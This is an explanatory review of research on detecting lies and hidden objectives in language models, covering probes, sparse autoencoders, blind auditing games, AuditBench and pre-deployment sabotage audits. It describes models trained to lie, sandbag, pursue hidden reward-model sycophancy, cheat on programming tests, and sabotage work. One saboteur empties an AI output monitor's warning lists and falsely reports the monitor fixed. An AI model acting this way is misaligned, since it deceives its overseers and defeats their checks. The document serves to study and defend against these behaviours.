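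*Liars' Bench*, released by Kretschmar and colleagues in 2025, spans six scenarios and includes both lies that models were instructed to tell and lies they were trained to tell. In Cooney and colleagues' summary of the results, the Apollo probe and a classifier based on the model's answers to unrelated follow-up questions both had close to chance accuracy in many settings. Mislabelled responses may explain some of this. In one scenario, models answer questions about dangerous knowledge under pressure not to help, and a wrong answer counts as a lie. An automated check by Cooney and colleagues contradicted 13% of the "honest" labels and 34% of the "lie" labels.

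### Models trained to lie

A model that says the sky is green is lying only if it still represents the sky as blue. Training might have changed that representation, or merely taught the model to say "green" by reflex. Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute examined seven families of open model organisms and found little evidence that most of them held the beliefs they were supposed to be lying about.

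They therefore built 13 of their own from two Qwen models that reason in writing before they answer. One always treats its user as a woman. When asked to translate a sentence into French, it reasons that the user is female and chooses feminine verb endings. When asked directly about the user's gender, it reasons that it knows but should deny knowing, then denies it. The team discarded any response whose reasoning did not show the belief.

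They report balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies caught and the share of honest answers passed, for which guessing gives 0.5. The comparison is with lies that the models told on instruction:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
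| "Did you lie?" probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The second probe reads the activations as the model answers the question "did you lie in the last message?". On trained lies, the Apollo probe had an AUROC of 0.75, meaning it still tended to rank lies above honest answers. But its balanced accuracy was close to guessing, because its threshold was set on ordinary chat and was poorly suited to these conversations.

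The Apollo probe did no better when Cooney and colleagues instructed an ordinary Qwen model to keep the gender secret, without training it to do so. Its balanced accuracy was 0.5, so training was not the cause of the probe's failure, or not the only one. The "Did you lie?" probe scored 0.85 on the instructed model, so fine-tuning does seem to have weakened the signal for that probe.

Another language model that read the written reasoning did best, at 0.82, but it had an advantage because the team had kept only lies that were visible in the reasoning. Proving that a model believes the opposite of what it says is already a form of lie detection, so every verified test case is one that some method can catch. Nobody has yet found a way around this circularity. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's Deception Team, March 2026) argues that monitoring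 a model's output has structural limits and that reading its internals is more promising. Results on instructed lies give some reason for optimism. Across 31 models with 2 billion to a trillion parameters, all four detectors did better on more capable models, though nobody has shown the same for trained lies.

Anthropic's own comparison, *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques on a diverse suite of dishonest models* (November 2025), used 32 model organisms, according to *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of November 2025*. Cooney and colleagues report that Apollo-style probes did poorly on Claude 3.5 Haiku. Asking models separately whether a response was a lie is much simpler and worked well, with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.88 according to the summary *Evaluating Honesty and Lie Detection in AI Models*. Asking had been useless on the sleeper agent that reasoned about concealment,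 so the baseline a probe has to beat depends heavily on the model.

Like linear probes, fine-tuned lie detectors can fail to generalise. In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) trained Gemma models to say whether they had lied. AUROC rose from 0.60 to 0.95 on the kinds of lie in the training data but reached only 0.70 to 0.75 on other kinds, barely better than asking a model without this training. Detectors trained on other kinds of lie almost never recognised deliberate underperformance.

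### The sandbagging game

Sandbagging, or deliberate underperformance, matters because developers use tests of dangerous abilities to decide how to release a model. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging*, Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) tried the Apollo method in an auditing game at the AI Security Institute. One team trained five models. Cedar did badly on most of the tests unless the prompt contained a password, Oak did badly only on computer security exercises with software tools, and the other three were benign. A second team, which did not have the passwords, had 160 person-hours to find the sandbagging models. These two models contain a planted cue, but unlike a sleeper agent's, it switches the bad behaviour off, so the investigators could observe that behaviour without knowing the cue.

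The probe correctly flagged Cedar, whose deception scores on many of the tests were high compared with both ordinary chat and a model the team knew to be benign. Checks after the game showed that Cedar's scores were lower when the password was present, both among questions it answered correctly and among those it got wrong. Tic-tac-toe was an exception, where good moves tended to score as more deceptive than blunders.

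The probe failed on Oak, with scores no higher during sandbagging than with the password. The first team had also trained Oak and one benign model to use double negatives in order to cause false alarms, and this worked. Another benign model, Maple, looked suspicious only because the sample of ordinary conversations used for comparison was too small. A larger and more varied sample removed the effect.

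The investigators' one useful check was to tell each model to underperform and see whether its probe score rose. Oak's score did not rise, so they rightly ignored its probe. But they did not trust Cedar's probe enough to act on it. They relied on reading transcripts and trying different prompts, classified one of the five models correctly, and declared Cedar the only one fit to deploy. When the rules later let them train the models, training on a single worked example of a task restored Cedar's performance and exposed it. This simpler method was the most effective detector in the game, though it sometimes improved benign models too.

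Taylor and colleagues trained Cedar to imitate a weaker model's answers, and they doubt that their models have any concept of themselves as sandbagging, so it is unclear what the probe detected in Cedar. A model that reasoned its way to underperforming might be easier or harder to detect.

### What a 1% false positive rate means in use

Suppose a model writes a million responses and 100 of them are deceptive. A probe that catches 95% of these at a false positive rate of 1% raises 95 true alarms. It also flags 1% of the other 999,900 responses, which is 9,999 false alarms. The chance that a given alarm is real is

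$$P(\text{deceptive} \mid \text{alarm}) = \frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.9\%$$

| Deceptive responses caught | False positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 73% | 1% | 73 | 9,999 | 0.7% |
| 95% | 1% | 95 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 95% | 0.1% | 95 | about 1,000 | 9% |
| 95% | 0.01% | 95 | about 100 | 49% |

That share depends mostly on the false positive rate and little on how much of the deception the probe catches, but a stricter threshold that lowers the false positive rate usually misses more deception. For example, *AgentDecept* (2026) used a probe on GLM-4.7-Flash, an open model, to look for falsified claims in records of Gemini agents at work. The probe's AUROC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of the cases at a 2% false positive rate and 18.9% at 1%.

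The usual remedy is to run a second, more resource-intensive check on whatever the probe flags. If that check kept 90% of the true alarms and 1% of the false ones, about 86 true alarms and 100 false ones would remain, and a person could read them all. This assumes that the second check doesn't make the same mistakes as the probe.

Auditing a whole model is less demanding because investigators can average the probe's scores over thousands of responses, which cancels out random errors. Averaging does not remove systematic errors, however. Maple's scores were raised across all its responses, so collecting more of them would only have made the investigators more confident in the wrong answer.

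### Probes that detect misuse

Probes already work as monitors for a different purpose, catching users who ask for help with cyberattacks. In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind developed probes that flag these requests by reading Gemini's activations on the user's prompt. Google used the findings to deploy such probes in its public Gemini products.

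The team chose its thresholds with the base rate in mind, counting a false alarm on ordinary traffic as ten times worse than a missed attack. The probe it selected flagged 0.7% of short ordinary prompts and missed 8.6% of short attacks. This probe has non-linear layers and uses the most suspicious short stretch of a prompt. Its weighted error was 2.6%, compared with 6.2% for a linear probe that averages over the whole prompt.

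Even a 0.7% rate would mean 7,000 false alarms in a million ordinary prompts. The best results came from combining the probe with a language model, where the probe classifies the clear cases and sends the uncertain ones to the language model. With about 8% of prompts going to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the combination made fewer weighted errors than either alone, though the error bars are wide. The probe costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as the language model, because Gemini computes the activations anyway.

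Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) keeps the linear probe, combining one that reads Claude Sonnet 4's activations with a small separate classifier to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. With the threshold set to refuse 0.1% of ordinary chat, the pair could be more robust than the small classifier alone while using a hundredth of the computing power. Errors were also less correlated between a probe and a separate classifier than between two separate classifiers, which makes a probe more useful as a second check. Determined attackers can still defeat monitors that read activations.

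Misuse is easier to label than deception because the evidence is in the text. A security expert can read a request and judge whether it asks for help with an attack, without deciding what Gemini believes or intends. Google's experts also labelled harmless questions that resemble attacks, such as how a famous breach happened, so the probe could learn to tell the two apart. Many ordinary prompts came from real traffic. To label lies, Hopkins and colleagues had to compare each answer with what the model said in a neutral setting. When they had another model review the results, about a quarter of the labels changed.

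## Sparse autoencoders in a blind audit of a hidden objective

Auditors who suspect that a model has a hidden objective, but don't know what it is, have no labelled examples to train a probe on. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (March 2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders could help in this situation. They trained a model to have a secret objective and gave it to four teams of researchers who knew nothing about its training. The fastest team used a sparse autoencoder to find the objective in an hour and a half, but later checks by the same researchers made this result less impressive.

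### The planted objective

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a chatbot's scores come from a reward model, a second network that is trained to imitate human ratings but makes systematic errors. A chatbot that knew about these errors might learn to pursue high scores for their own sake, even when it knew that users would dislike the result. Marks and colleagues call this objective reward-model sycophancy, and chose it for the audit because they think ordinary training could produce it.

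They started from Claude 3.5 Haiku and trained it in three stages:

1. Haiku learned from 522,670 generated documents, such as paper abstracts, company memos and chat logs, about a fictional Oxford study of 52 biases in reward models. According to the documents, reward models prefer recipes with chocolate in them, however unsuitable, and penalise health advice that tells people to see a doctor. Researchers call this way of planting a belief synthetic document fine-tuning.
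2. The model then imitated about 74,000 conversations, many of which exploited some of 47 of the biases. The team filtered out conversations in which any of the other five could have applied.
3. Reinforcement learning rewarded the model for exploiting the 47 biases and heavily penalised any mention of reward-model errors. A quarter of the prompts were attempts to make it confess.

The team measured how often the model exploited a bias when it had the opportunity, for example by putting chocolate in a recipe:

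| Stage | 47 trained biases | 5 held-out biases |
|---|---|---|
| Original Haiku | 23% | 17% |
| After the documents | 21% | 20% |
| After imitation | 33% | 34% |
| After reinforcement learning | 37% | 45% |

The original model's rates are above zero because some of these behaviours are normal in moderation. The evidence for an objective is in the right-hand column. Nothing connects the 52 behaviours except the belief that reward models like them, so a model that shows the five held-out behaviours is probably acting on that belief. When the team skipped the documents and kept the other two stages, the held-out rate rose only from 17% to 20%.

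A manual review found a few imitation examples that showed held-out biases despite the filter. But the held-out rate also rose in a version of the model that skipped the imitation stage, so those examples cannot fully explain the increase.

Another test used biases new to the model. The prompt contained several news articles, one of which reported that reward models favor code blocks, and asked about a different article, such as one on solar panels. The trained model tended to add a pointless code block to its answer. It did so less often when the article attributed the preference to mathematicians or physicists, so suggestibility alone does not explain the behavior.

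Before the last stage, the model revealed its hidden objective too easily for an audit to be interesting. When asked why it wrote Python variable names in an unusual style, it mentioned reward-model biases in 23% of its answers. The last stage cut the rate at which it discussed the biases under new attacks from 39% to 3%.

Unlike a sleeper agent, this model organism has no trigger. Anyone who chats with it will soon notice odd behaviour, and the auditors have to find the reason for it.

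### The rules and the four teams

The organisers planned about a day of open investigation. They would then point out the model's odd habit of ending poems with a verse about the poem itself, and give the teams about two more days to explain it. This habit was one of the held-out biases, so the conversations given to the teams contained no examples of it. To succeed, a team had to attribute the habit to known biases in reward models and list more than 90% of those biases.

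Three teams received the model's weights and samples of its training data. The largest sample had 4.5 million text sequences, of which 1 in 10,000 was synthetic text about the biases and the rest came from Anthropic's ordinary training data. The fourth team, researchers from outside Anthropic, could only send prompts to the model and read its replies.

| Team | Access | Route | Elapsed hours | Researcher-hours |
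|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | A latent led to the documents | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, data, sparse autoencoders | Latents and prefilled replies, then a latent that led to the documents | 11 | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and data, no sparse autoencoders | Prefilled replies, then a keyword search | 6 | 10 |
| 4 | Prompts and replies only | Failed | Over 14 | Over 70 |

Each team's hours are the time it took to discover that the model had learned about the biases. After that, the full list was easy to get, because the model would recite all 52 when asked about the Oxford study by name.

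Team 3 wrote the start of a reply, imitating a private scratchpad and ending with "I should remember not to mention", and had the model continue it. Over hundreds of samples, the continuations repeatedly mentioned reward models and an Oxford study. The team was about to search the data for those terms when it found the documents by luck, through a made-up name that the document generator had used too often.

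Team 4 noticed that the model rated its own sycophancy at 8.5 out of 10, but the team never identified the cause and listed fewer than 15% of the behaviours. Without the training data, it could not rule out that the developers had trained each quirk in directly. The team's failure suggests that ordinary questioning was not enough to reveal the hidden objective, although one reader of the published results doubted that the team was as skilled as professional jailbreakers. The failure provides no evidence about sparse autoencoders, because the team lacked both these and the training data that every successful team used.

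Team 1's time is also misleading, because the organisers formed the team after one of its members had solved the task. They had planned a single team with sparse autoencoders, but one member, Jack Lindsey, was working from New York and found the documents before most of his colleagues in California were awake. The organisers then put him and anyone who had seen his solution in Team 1, and everyone else in Team 2. Team 2 had the same tools and needed three times as many researcher-hours as the team without them. In a trial before the game, another researcher with the same access failed to find a prototype's objective in nine hours.

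### From a prompt to the training documents

Lindsey had trained some of the dictionaries himself. The one he used was a crosscoder, a variant of the sparse autoencoder that covers several layers of the model at once. His route had five steps:

1. The game's instructions mentioned "potentially concerning" behaviour. On his second attempt he wrote the prompt "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors."
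2. He ran the model on this sentence and recorded how active each latent was at the final full stop.
3. He ranked the latents by activity and worked down the list. For each one, he looked at the training texts on which it was most active.
4. After almost 200 latents, he reached one whose top texts discussed biases in reward models.
5. Those texts were the synthetic documents, which gave him the model's secret.

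He would have found the latent much sooner at the word "behaviors" than at the full stop. After the game, the team trained a new dictionary of a million latents on the largest data sample alone. In that dictionary, a latent for the biases ranked sixth at a single word of the same prompt and 37th when the team summed its activity over the whole sentence.

Team 2 found a similar latent, but in more steps. It first found a latent that was active when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and then examined latents with similar directions in the dictionary. One of these led to a few training conversations in which the organisers had accidentally left scratchpad tags. The team used the tags to get the model to describe more of its habits, then put everything it had found into one prompt. The eighth most active latent on that prompt was about reward-model biases.

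### Semantic search as a baseline

In a post with the same title as the paper, *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Anthropic's researchers write that Team 1's success astonished them at first. The dictionary seemed to have extracted hidden knowledge (something the model knows but does not disclose). If so, an audit might require little more than prompting the model about its motives and patiently examining its active latents.

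They then tried a much cheaper method. Semantic search uses an embedding model, which turns a text into a list of numbers so that texts on similar subjects get similar lists. If $e(q)$ is the list for a query and $e(d)$ the list for a document, the search ranks documents by

$$\text{sim}(q,d) = \frac{e(q)^\top e(d)}{\lVert e(q) \rVert\,\lVert e(d) \rVert}$$

The team used a small outside model, with about 600 million parameters, to rank documents against a query. A synthetic document ranked 20th when the query was Team 1's sentence, and one ranked first when the query was Team 2's list of behaviours. Searching for the words "concerning behavior" would also have worked, because about 1 in 27 of the documents it returned was synthetic.

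This result weakens the claim about hidden knowledge because the embedding model had no access to the audited model. It could find the documents only because they were on the same subject as the query, AI systems that behave in unintended ways. The latent may have been responding to the subject too. It also weakens the practical case, since a developer can run such a search without training a dictionary. (The game let teams use other models only by sampling text from them, which may have ruled this search out. A real auditor would face no such rule.)

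Marks later set out a standard for such comparisons in *downstream applications as validation of interpretability*. The task's goal should make sense without reference to interpretability, and the tool should be compared with the best existing method, not just the best one its makers know. He cites saliency maps as a warning. These highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a classifier, but they looked just as convincing for a network with random weights, so they may have done little more than detect edges. Team 1's result fails this standard because search achieved the same result with the same data.

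### Where search failed and latents did not

The two methods performed differently when the team gave them examples of the bad behaviour instead of descriptions of it. Search usually failed on examples unless they mentioned AI. Searching the data for a chocolate omelette recipe, for instance, returns other recipes.

The team got better results from latents, which it tested on six short conversations that each showed one bias. Three of the biases came from the trained set and three were held out. When latents were ranked by their sums over the whole conversation, one about reward-model biases placed between 18th and 62nd out of a million in every case. An auditor who read as many latents as Team 1 did would have found it from any of the six conversations.

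Another of the team's tests has no counterpart in search. Chat transcripts contain a special token that marks the start of the assistant's turn, and the team guessed that a model might store information about its own character there. They recorded which latents were active on this token after each of 100 ordinary questions. Only 83 latents were active on more than 90% of the tokens, and two of these, active on 96% and 91%, were about reward-model biases. An auditor could read all 83 without first noticing odd behaviour or thinking of a query.

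Marks and colleagues take these results as evidence that sparse autoencoders can uncover hidden knowledge. The results are better evidence than Team 1's win, but the researchers who produced them already knew the hidden objective, and they focused on the assistant token only after seeing a relevant latent there. The evidence would also be weaker if similar latents were just as active in the original Haiku, since a token that introduces an AI assistant might activate many latents about AI.

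The six conversations and the token test may also overlap. Every conversation contains the assistant token, so a latent that is nearly always active there will have a high total whatever the conversation is about. Activity at the odd behaviour itself is cleaner evidence. A relevant latent ranked 20th for chocolate in the omelette and 13th for the atomic number of gold in an answer about wedding rings. In the other four conversations, no relevant latent ranked in the top 100 at the word the team examined.

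A latent can also support a causal test, which a search result cannot. The team raised and lowered one latent $f$ at a time and measured the change in the probability of the odd text $C$ after the prompt $P$:

$$SE_\alpha = \log p\big(C \mid P,\, f \to (1+\alpha) f\big) - \log p\big(C \mid P,\, f \to (1-\alpha) f\big)$$

A positive value means the latent makes the text more likely. With a large change ($\alpha = 4$), latents about the biases ranked between third and 63rd by the size of their effect in all six conversations. The effect was in the expected direction for chocolate, but for unprompted compliments in Chinese, the latent with the third-largest effect made the compliment less likely, and the team could not explain why. After seeing what worked, the team also chose to use the large change and ignore the sign. The test links the latents to the behaviour but does not yet explain how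 they produce it.

### How much depended on the documents

The game was easier than a real audit in that a small set of documents explicitly stated the model's hidden objective, and all three successful teams won by finding those documents. The organisers had also packed the synthetic documents together, so anyone who found one saw several. Outside the game, a hidden objective might emerge from many weak influences, with no text that describes it.

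The sparse autoencoder analysis depended on these documents in two ways. The autoencoder learned its latents from data that included them, which may be why it had a latent for reward-model biases. The auditors then interpreted that latent by reading the texts that activated it most. Without the documents, the latent might not exist, or it might appear only vaguely related to flawed AI.

Explicit documents probably also helped methods that use only the model's output. Outside the usual chat format, the team gave the model an unfinished sentence about the cause of the assistant's strange behaviour, and 11.4% of the completions revealed the biases. With an empty prompt, 2.4% of the outputs did. Marks and colleagues expect such methods to work less well on a model that was not trained on a description of its own objective.

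They conclude that interpretability can in principle add real value to an alignment audit, but that it would take more blind games to show whether it does in practice. Four teams of different sizes are too few to rank the methods. When Anthropic later released a public copy of the model, it found a related latent there too, but without a game it could not tell whether the latent would have helped an auditor. Auditors may not always need the documents. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, found that AI investigators with a newer tool could identify the original model's hidden objective without them.

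### Finding an unknown behaviour and detecting a known one

A probe would have been little use to Team 1. To train one, Lindsey would have needed examples in which the model was representing reward-model errors and examples in which it was not. Such a probe might have worked well, but anyone who thought of building it would already have worked out most of the hidden objective. An auditor who had noticed the model putting chocolate in recipes where it didn't belong could have trained a probe for that behavior, but it would have detected only what was already visible in the replies.

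Anthropic's defection probe needs no examples of defection, but it would not have shown an auditor what was wrong either, because it returns only a single number for each prompt. An auditor might have inferred from a high number that something was wrong, but the game's instructions had already suggested that. With the latent, an auditor could read the texts that came with it and find the cause stated there.

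*Position* describes the same difference in terms of what a researcher starts with. Detection starts with a known concept that the tool has to recognise reliably, whereas discovery starts without the concept, and the tool only has to put it on a list short enough to check. Once researchers have the concept, they can test it directly and stop using the latent.

Errors therefore do much less harm in discovery. Lindsey read almost 200 latents to find one that mattered, so about 0.5% of his leads were good. An alarm that was right so rarely would waste most of its users' time every day. But an auditor needs to find the right lead only once, and can confirm it by reading the documents or asking the model about them.

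However, semantic search needs no labelled examples either, so this advantage over probes does not make sparse autoencoders the best tool for discovery. In a later exchange about such results, Marks wrote that the search baseline had changed his view of interpretability as a whole more than his view of sparse autoencoders. Training data was easier to understand by other means than he had realised, he wrote, so there were fewer tasks on which interpretability could outperform other methods.

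He also attributed only about 35% of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated. He expected more from cases where people can name the problem but cannot collect data that isolates it. For example, a model that reports its own beliefs may give the same answers as one that repeats people's existing beliefs back to them, on every example a developer can label. Another participant doubted that this would happen often, since a developer willing to put a lot of work into interpretability could instead work on creating the missing data.

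## Sparse autoencoders compared with other audit tools

The blind audit of Haiku by four human teams was too small to rank the methods, and the teams could not repeat it once they knew the answer. A fair comparison needs many audits of many models, with the same investigator using a different tool each time. Researchers made this possible by replacing the human teams with AI agents.

### AI agents as investigators

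Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* (July 2025) describes three auditing agents. The first, an investigator with chat, data-analysis and interpretability tools, played the game that Marks and colleagues had set the human teams and won 13% of the time. It tended to fixate on its first hypothesis. Running many copies in parallel and pooling their findings raised the win rate to 42%. The second agent writes tests for a behaviour that a researcher names. In 88% of runs, its tests distinguished models with the behaviour from models without it. Anthropic built the third agent for the pre-release audit of Claude 4. It holds hundreds of probing conversations at once and found 7 of 10 planted behaviours, but a person has to review the many suspicious transcripts it produces.

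Interpretability tools and semantic search were both key to the investigator agent's wins. But in that game, both can lead to training documents that state the hidden objective, so the result does not show how useful a sparse autoencoder is to an auditor who has no training data to search. The agent's success rate may also be too high, because the team developed the agent on the same game.

### Secrets that a model denies knowing

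Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, gave their auditors no training data. They fine-tuned three kinds of model to use a piece of knowledge while denying that they had it:

- The Taboo model gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says the word.
- The side-constraint model follows a hidden instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and refuses to reveal it.
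- The gender model answers as if it knows whether the user is a man or a woman, and denies knowing.

The auditor was another language model, always smaller than the one it audited. It had to guess the secret from a single exchange and the output of one tool.

Lindsey had ranked latents by how active they were and had to read almost 200 of them. Cywiński and colleagues also took account of how rare each latent $f$ is:

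$$\text{score}(f) = \left(\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{i \in S} a_f(i)\right)\log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

Here $S$ is a chosen set of tokens, $a_f(i)$ is the latent's activity at token $i$, and $d_f$ is the share of tokens in a large body of text on which the latent is active. For the same average activity, a latent active on one token in 10,000 scores four times as high as one active on one token in ten.

On ordinary requests, the top latents and the logit lens both improved the auditor's guesses in most settings. The logit lens converts a middle layer's activations directly into the tokens they would predict. The team then took the same readings from the original models, which had no secret. These did not help the auditor, except that the original Llama could already decode some Base64. This control shows that most of the signal came from the planted secret, whereas the Haiku audit did not establish whether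 similar latents would have been active in the original model.

Simpler methods did better when the auditor could ask for the secret outright. The team started the model's reply with "My secret is:" and let it continue, or had the model write the user's next message instead of its own. Both methods succeeded more than 90% of the time on the gender and side-constraint models. Almost nothing worked on the Taboo model, because training had strongly suppressed the English word. Starting the reply worked better on that model when the team also asked for the word in another language.

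Tools that read activations helped less with direct questions about a model's secret, because the model can refuse to answer without using the secret. Its activations may then contain no trace of it. An auditor with a sparse autoencoder therefore has to find a prompt on which the model uses the secret.

The first draft of the work reported much better results for these tools on the Taboo model. The team had trained that model without any unrelated chat, which biased its activations towards the secret. They corrected this by adding ten times as much unrelated chat as material about the secret.

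### AuditBench

In a real audit, the investigator also decides what to try next. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models for an AI investigator to audit. Each is a version of Llama 3.3 70B that plays a fictional assistant called PRISM-4 and has one of 14 hidden behaviours. Some of these, such as flattery, appear in ordinary conversation, while others appear only in certain contexts. For example, one model favours Russia's interests in policy discussions, and another gives only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers but treats everyone else normally.

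The team trained the model to show each behaviour in two ways. Transcript distillation used 3,000 conversations that show the behaviour and 3,000 ordinary ones. Synthetic document fine-tuning used 40,000 documents about fictional evaluations in which PRISM-4 had shown the behaviour.

Many of the models confessed too easily to be realistic. In a summary of the work, Sheshadri and colleagues report that models trained on documents confessed on about 51% of test prompts, and those trained on transcripts on 9%. They therefore trained each model not to confess, in two ways. Supervised fine-tuning had the model imitate answers from which they had removed the confession. Kahneman-Tversky Optimization (KTO) also used the original confessions as examples of what not to say, and produced models that were harder to audit. Combining 14 behaviours, two ways of planting them and two ways of preventing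 confession gave 56 models.

The investigator, Claude Haiku 4.5, could always chat with the model being audited and add to that model's standing instructions. In 12 of the 13 set-ups it also had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens it made ten guesses, and the run counted as a success if a second language model judged that any of them described the planted behaviour. The team ran the investigator 16 times for each combination of model and tool, for a total of more than 11,000 audits.

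Five of the tools use the model's activations. For the sparse autoencoder tool, the team ran the model on 50 general questions and took the 50 most active latents at each token. A language model then removed latents about syntax, along with any tokens whose latents had no common theme. The investigator received short descriptions of the rest.

An activation oracle answers in sentences. Anthropic describes the method as training language models to answer questions about their own activations. In AuditBench, the oracle described the activations at each token five times because its answers vary.

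The other white-box tools were the logit lens and two kinds of steering. Each kind of steering adds a fixed vector to the model's activations as it writes a reply, which the investigator sees beside the model's normal reply. One vector was meant to make the model more honest, and the other to make it respond as if someone had started a confession for it.

The remaining tools need only the model's text. Three of them get around the assistant's usual role by starting its reply for it, having it write the user's message, or having it continue plain text with no chat format. Each also comes in a "scaffolded" version, in which a helper model writes 20 or 100 varied inputs and returns all the results together.

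| Extra tool | Success rate, all 56 models |
|---|---|
| None (chat alone) | 35.5% |
| Continuing plain text, scaffolded | 58.0% |
| Writing the user's message, scaffolded | 53.2% |
| Starting the reply, scaffolded | 51.6% |
| The same three without scaffolding | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Summaries from Petri, an automated red-teaming agent | 30.9% |
| Honesty steering | 22.3% |

Sparse autoencoders and the logit lens provided little benefit on any type of model. As a group, the five white-box tools helped on one type and did harm on two others:

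| Behaviour planted with | Training against confession | Average change from chat alone, five white-box tools |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Supervised | From 40.2% to 46.9% |
| Transcripts | Supervised | About 1 point higher |
| Documents | KTO | 3.5 points lower |
| Transcripts | KTO | 3.8 points lower |

The four types contain equal numbers of models, so these changes almost cancel out. Honesty steering caused much of the harm, and the other four tools average about three points above chat alone. Activation oracles and confession-based steering performed best.

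The best prompting tool's success rate also depended a lot on how the team had planted the behaviour. Scaffolded text continuation succeeded on 86.6% of runs against document-trained models with supervised training against confession, and on 82.6% with KTO. Its overall average was 58.0%, so its rate on the transcript-trained models must have been about 31%. A model trained on documents about its own behaviour can apparently write more of them, but this doesn't help auditors with a model that wasn't trained on such documents. On the hardest type, trained on transcripts and then with KTO, 9 of the 12 tools did worse than chat alone and none did more than 2.1 points better. The comparison therefore shows that prompting beats sparse autoencoders on some planted behaviours, but not that auditors have a good method for the difficult ones.

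The figures come from corrected models. While checking the transcripts, the team noticed that some KTO models went on to invent a user reply. On average, 11.2% of the KTO training pairs mistakenly contained a user's message in place of the assistant's answer. The team fixed the data, retrained the models and repeated the experiments. Before the correction, the success rate for chat alone was about 37%.

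### When a latent helped and when it did not

One of the planted behaviours is scepticism about AI regulation, which the model expresses when a conversation turns to specific legislation. When the model had been trained on documents and then given supervised training, the investigator found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs using chat alone and in 8 using the sparse autoencoder. The tool listed latents for AI governance, regulation and criticism of government, and the investigator questioned the model about AI policy until the bias became clear.

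Other tools did better on the same model. Activation oracles led to 14 successful runs, while scaffolded text continuation and scaffolded reply-starting each led to 15. The gain from the sparse autoencoder averages only about three percentage points over the 14 behaviours.

Another model cheats on impossible programming tasks by writing code that produces the expected test answers, then presents the code as a complete solution. For this model, the tool listed a relevant latent for "competitive programming problem input/output format specifications", but the investigator asked general questions about puzzles and code and never tested for the cheating.

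In both cases the latents identified a subject. An unusual stance on AI regulation is easy to guess once the subject is known, but a model can do many odd things with programming problems. Most of the 14 behaviours concern how the model treats people or what it does in a particular situation, which a list of subjects is unlikely to convey. None of the white-box tools exposed the favouritism towards Anthropic researchers. Having the model write user messages exposed it in 15 of 16 runs on one version of the model and 14 of 16 on another, because the model wrote messages from users who said they worked at Anthropic.

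AuditBench also tested sparse autoencoders under less favourable conditions than the Haiku audit. It used a public dictionary for the ordinary Llama model, so the dictionary had no latents learned from the planted documents. The investigator could not choose the prompts and saw only descriptions of the latents, whereas in the Haiku audit Lindsey wrote his own prompt and read the training texts that activated each latent. A tool without these limits might do better, but a real auditor may not have the training data it needs.

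### Why evidence did not lead to answers

Sheshadri and colleagues also scored the tools without an investigator, by having a language model judge whether their output pointed to the planted behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to improve the audits. The team calls this the tool-to-agent gap and gives three causes.

The investigator often neglected useful tools. It never used plain-text continuation in two thirds of the runs that offered it. When it could start the model's reply, it often chose words that the model would probably have written anyway. Scaffolding made such a difference because the helper model did this work for the investigator.

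Noisy tools also distracted investigators from methods that would have worked. Investigators that read the Petri summaries questioned the model about a third as often as those with chat alone, and half of them used those questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation. Honesty steering made models claim faults they did not have.

The third cause is that recognising evidence for a known behaviour is much easier than working out the behaviour from the evidence. The judge in the separate test of evidence knew the answer, but the investigator did not. This difficulty applies to the programming latent, and it also arises outside interpretability. For example, the Petri summaries directly described how one model becomes drastically more cheerful as a conversation goes on, but the investigators mistook this for sycophancy.

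The follow-up experiments on Haiku have the same weakness, which is a reason to discount their rankings of latents until someone who doesn't know the answer has used them. The investigator may also explain some of the gap, since Haiku 4.5 is a small model and Sheshadri and colleagues expect that more capable agents may need less help with their tools.

### The overt saboteurs

Anthropic has also run a blind test of the kind of audit it performs before a release. In *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three versions of Claude Sonnet 4.5 to sabotage work at Anthropic. They generated the training examples by instructing a model to sabotage real internal tasks, then deleted the instruction and the model's reasoning from the examples. One saboteur trained on examples of blatant damage. The other two trained on subtler examples,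 and one of them also trained on documents that supplied a motive. None learned to hide from auditors. Two benign models served as controls.

Petri produced about 2,100 transcripts from about 700 starting instructions. A researcher, Sam Bowman, then had two hours to decide which of the five models were saboteurs, and he got all five right. He was more than 97% confident that each saboteur was one, and less than 50% confident that each of the two benign models was. In one transcript, a saboteur had to repair a crashing program that monitors AI outputs for misbehaviour. The saboteur emptied the program's lists of warning signs for deception and self-preservation, then reported that the program was fixed.

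Petri's overall report exposed only the saboteur trained on blatant damage. Its notes on individual transcripts almost always flagged sabotage by the other two saboteurs, but this evidence was lost when Petri summarised and averaged thousands of transcripts. The benign models also misbehaved erratically, and more than released Claude models do, so their averages looked similar to those of the two saboteurs. Bowman caught these two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. As in AuditBench, the automated auditor had evidence that it did not use.

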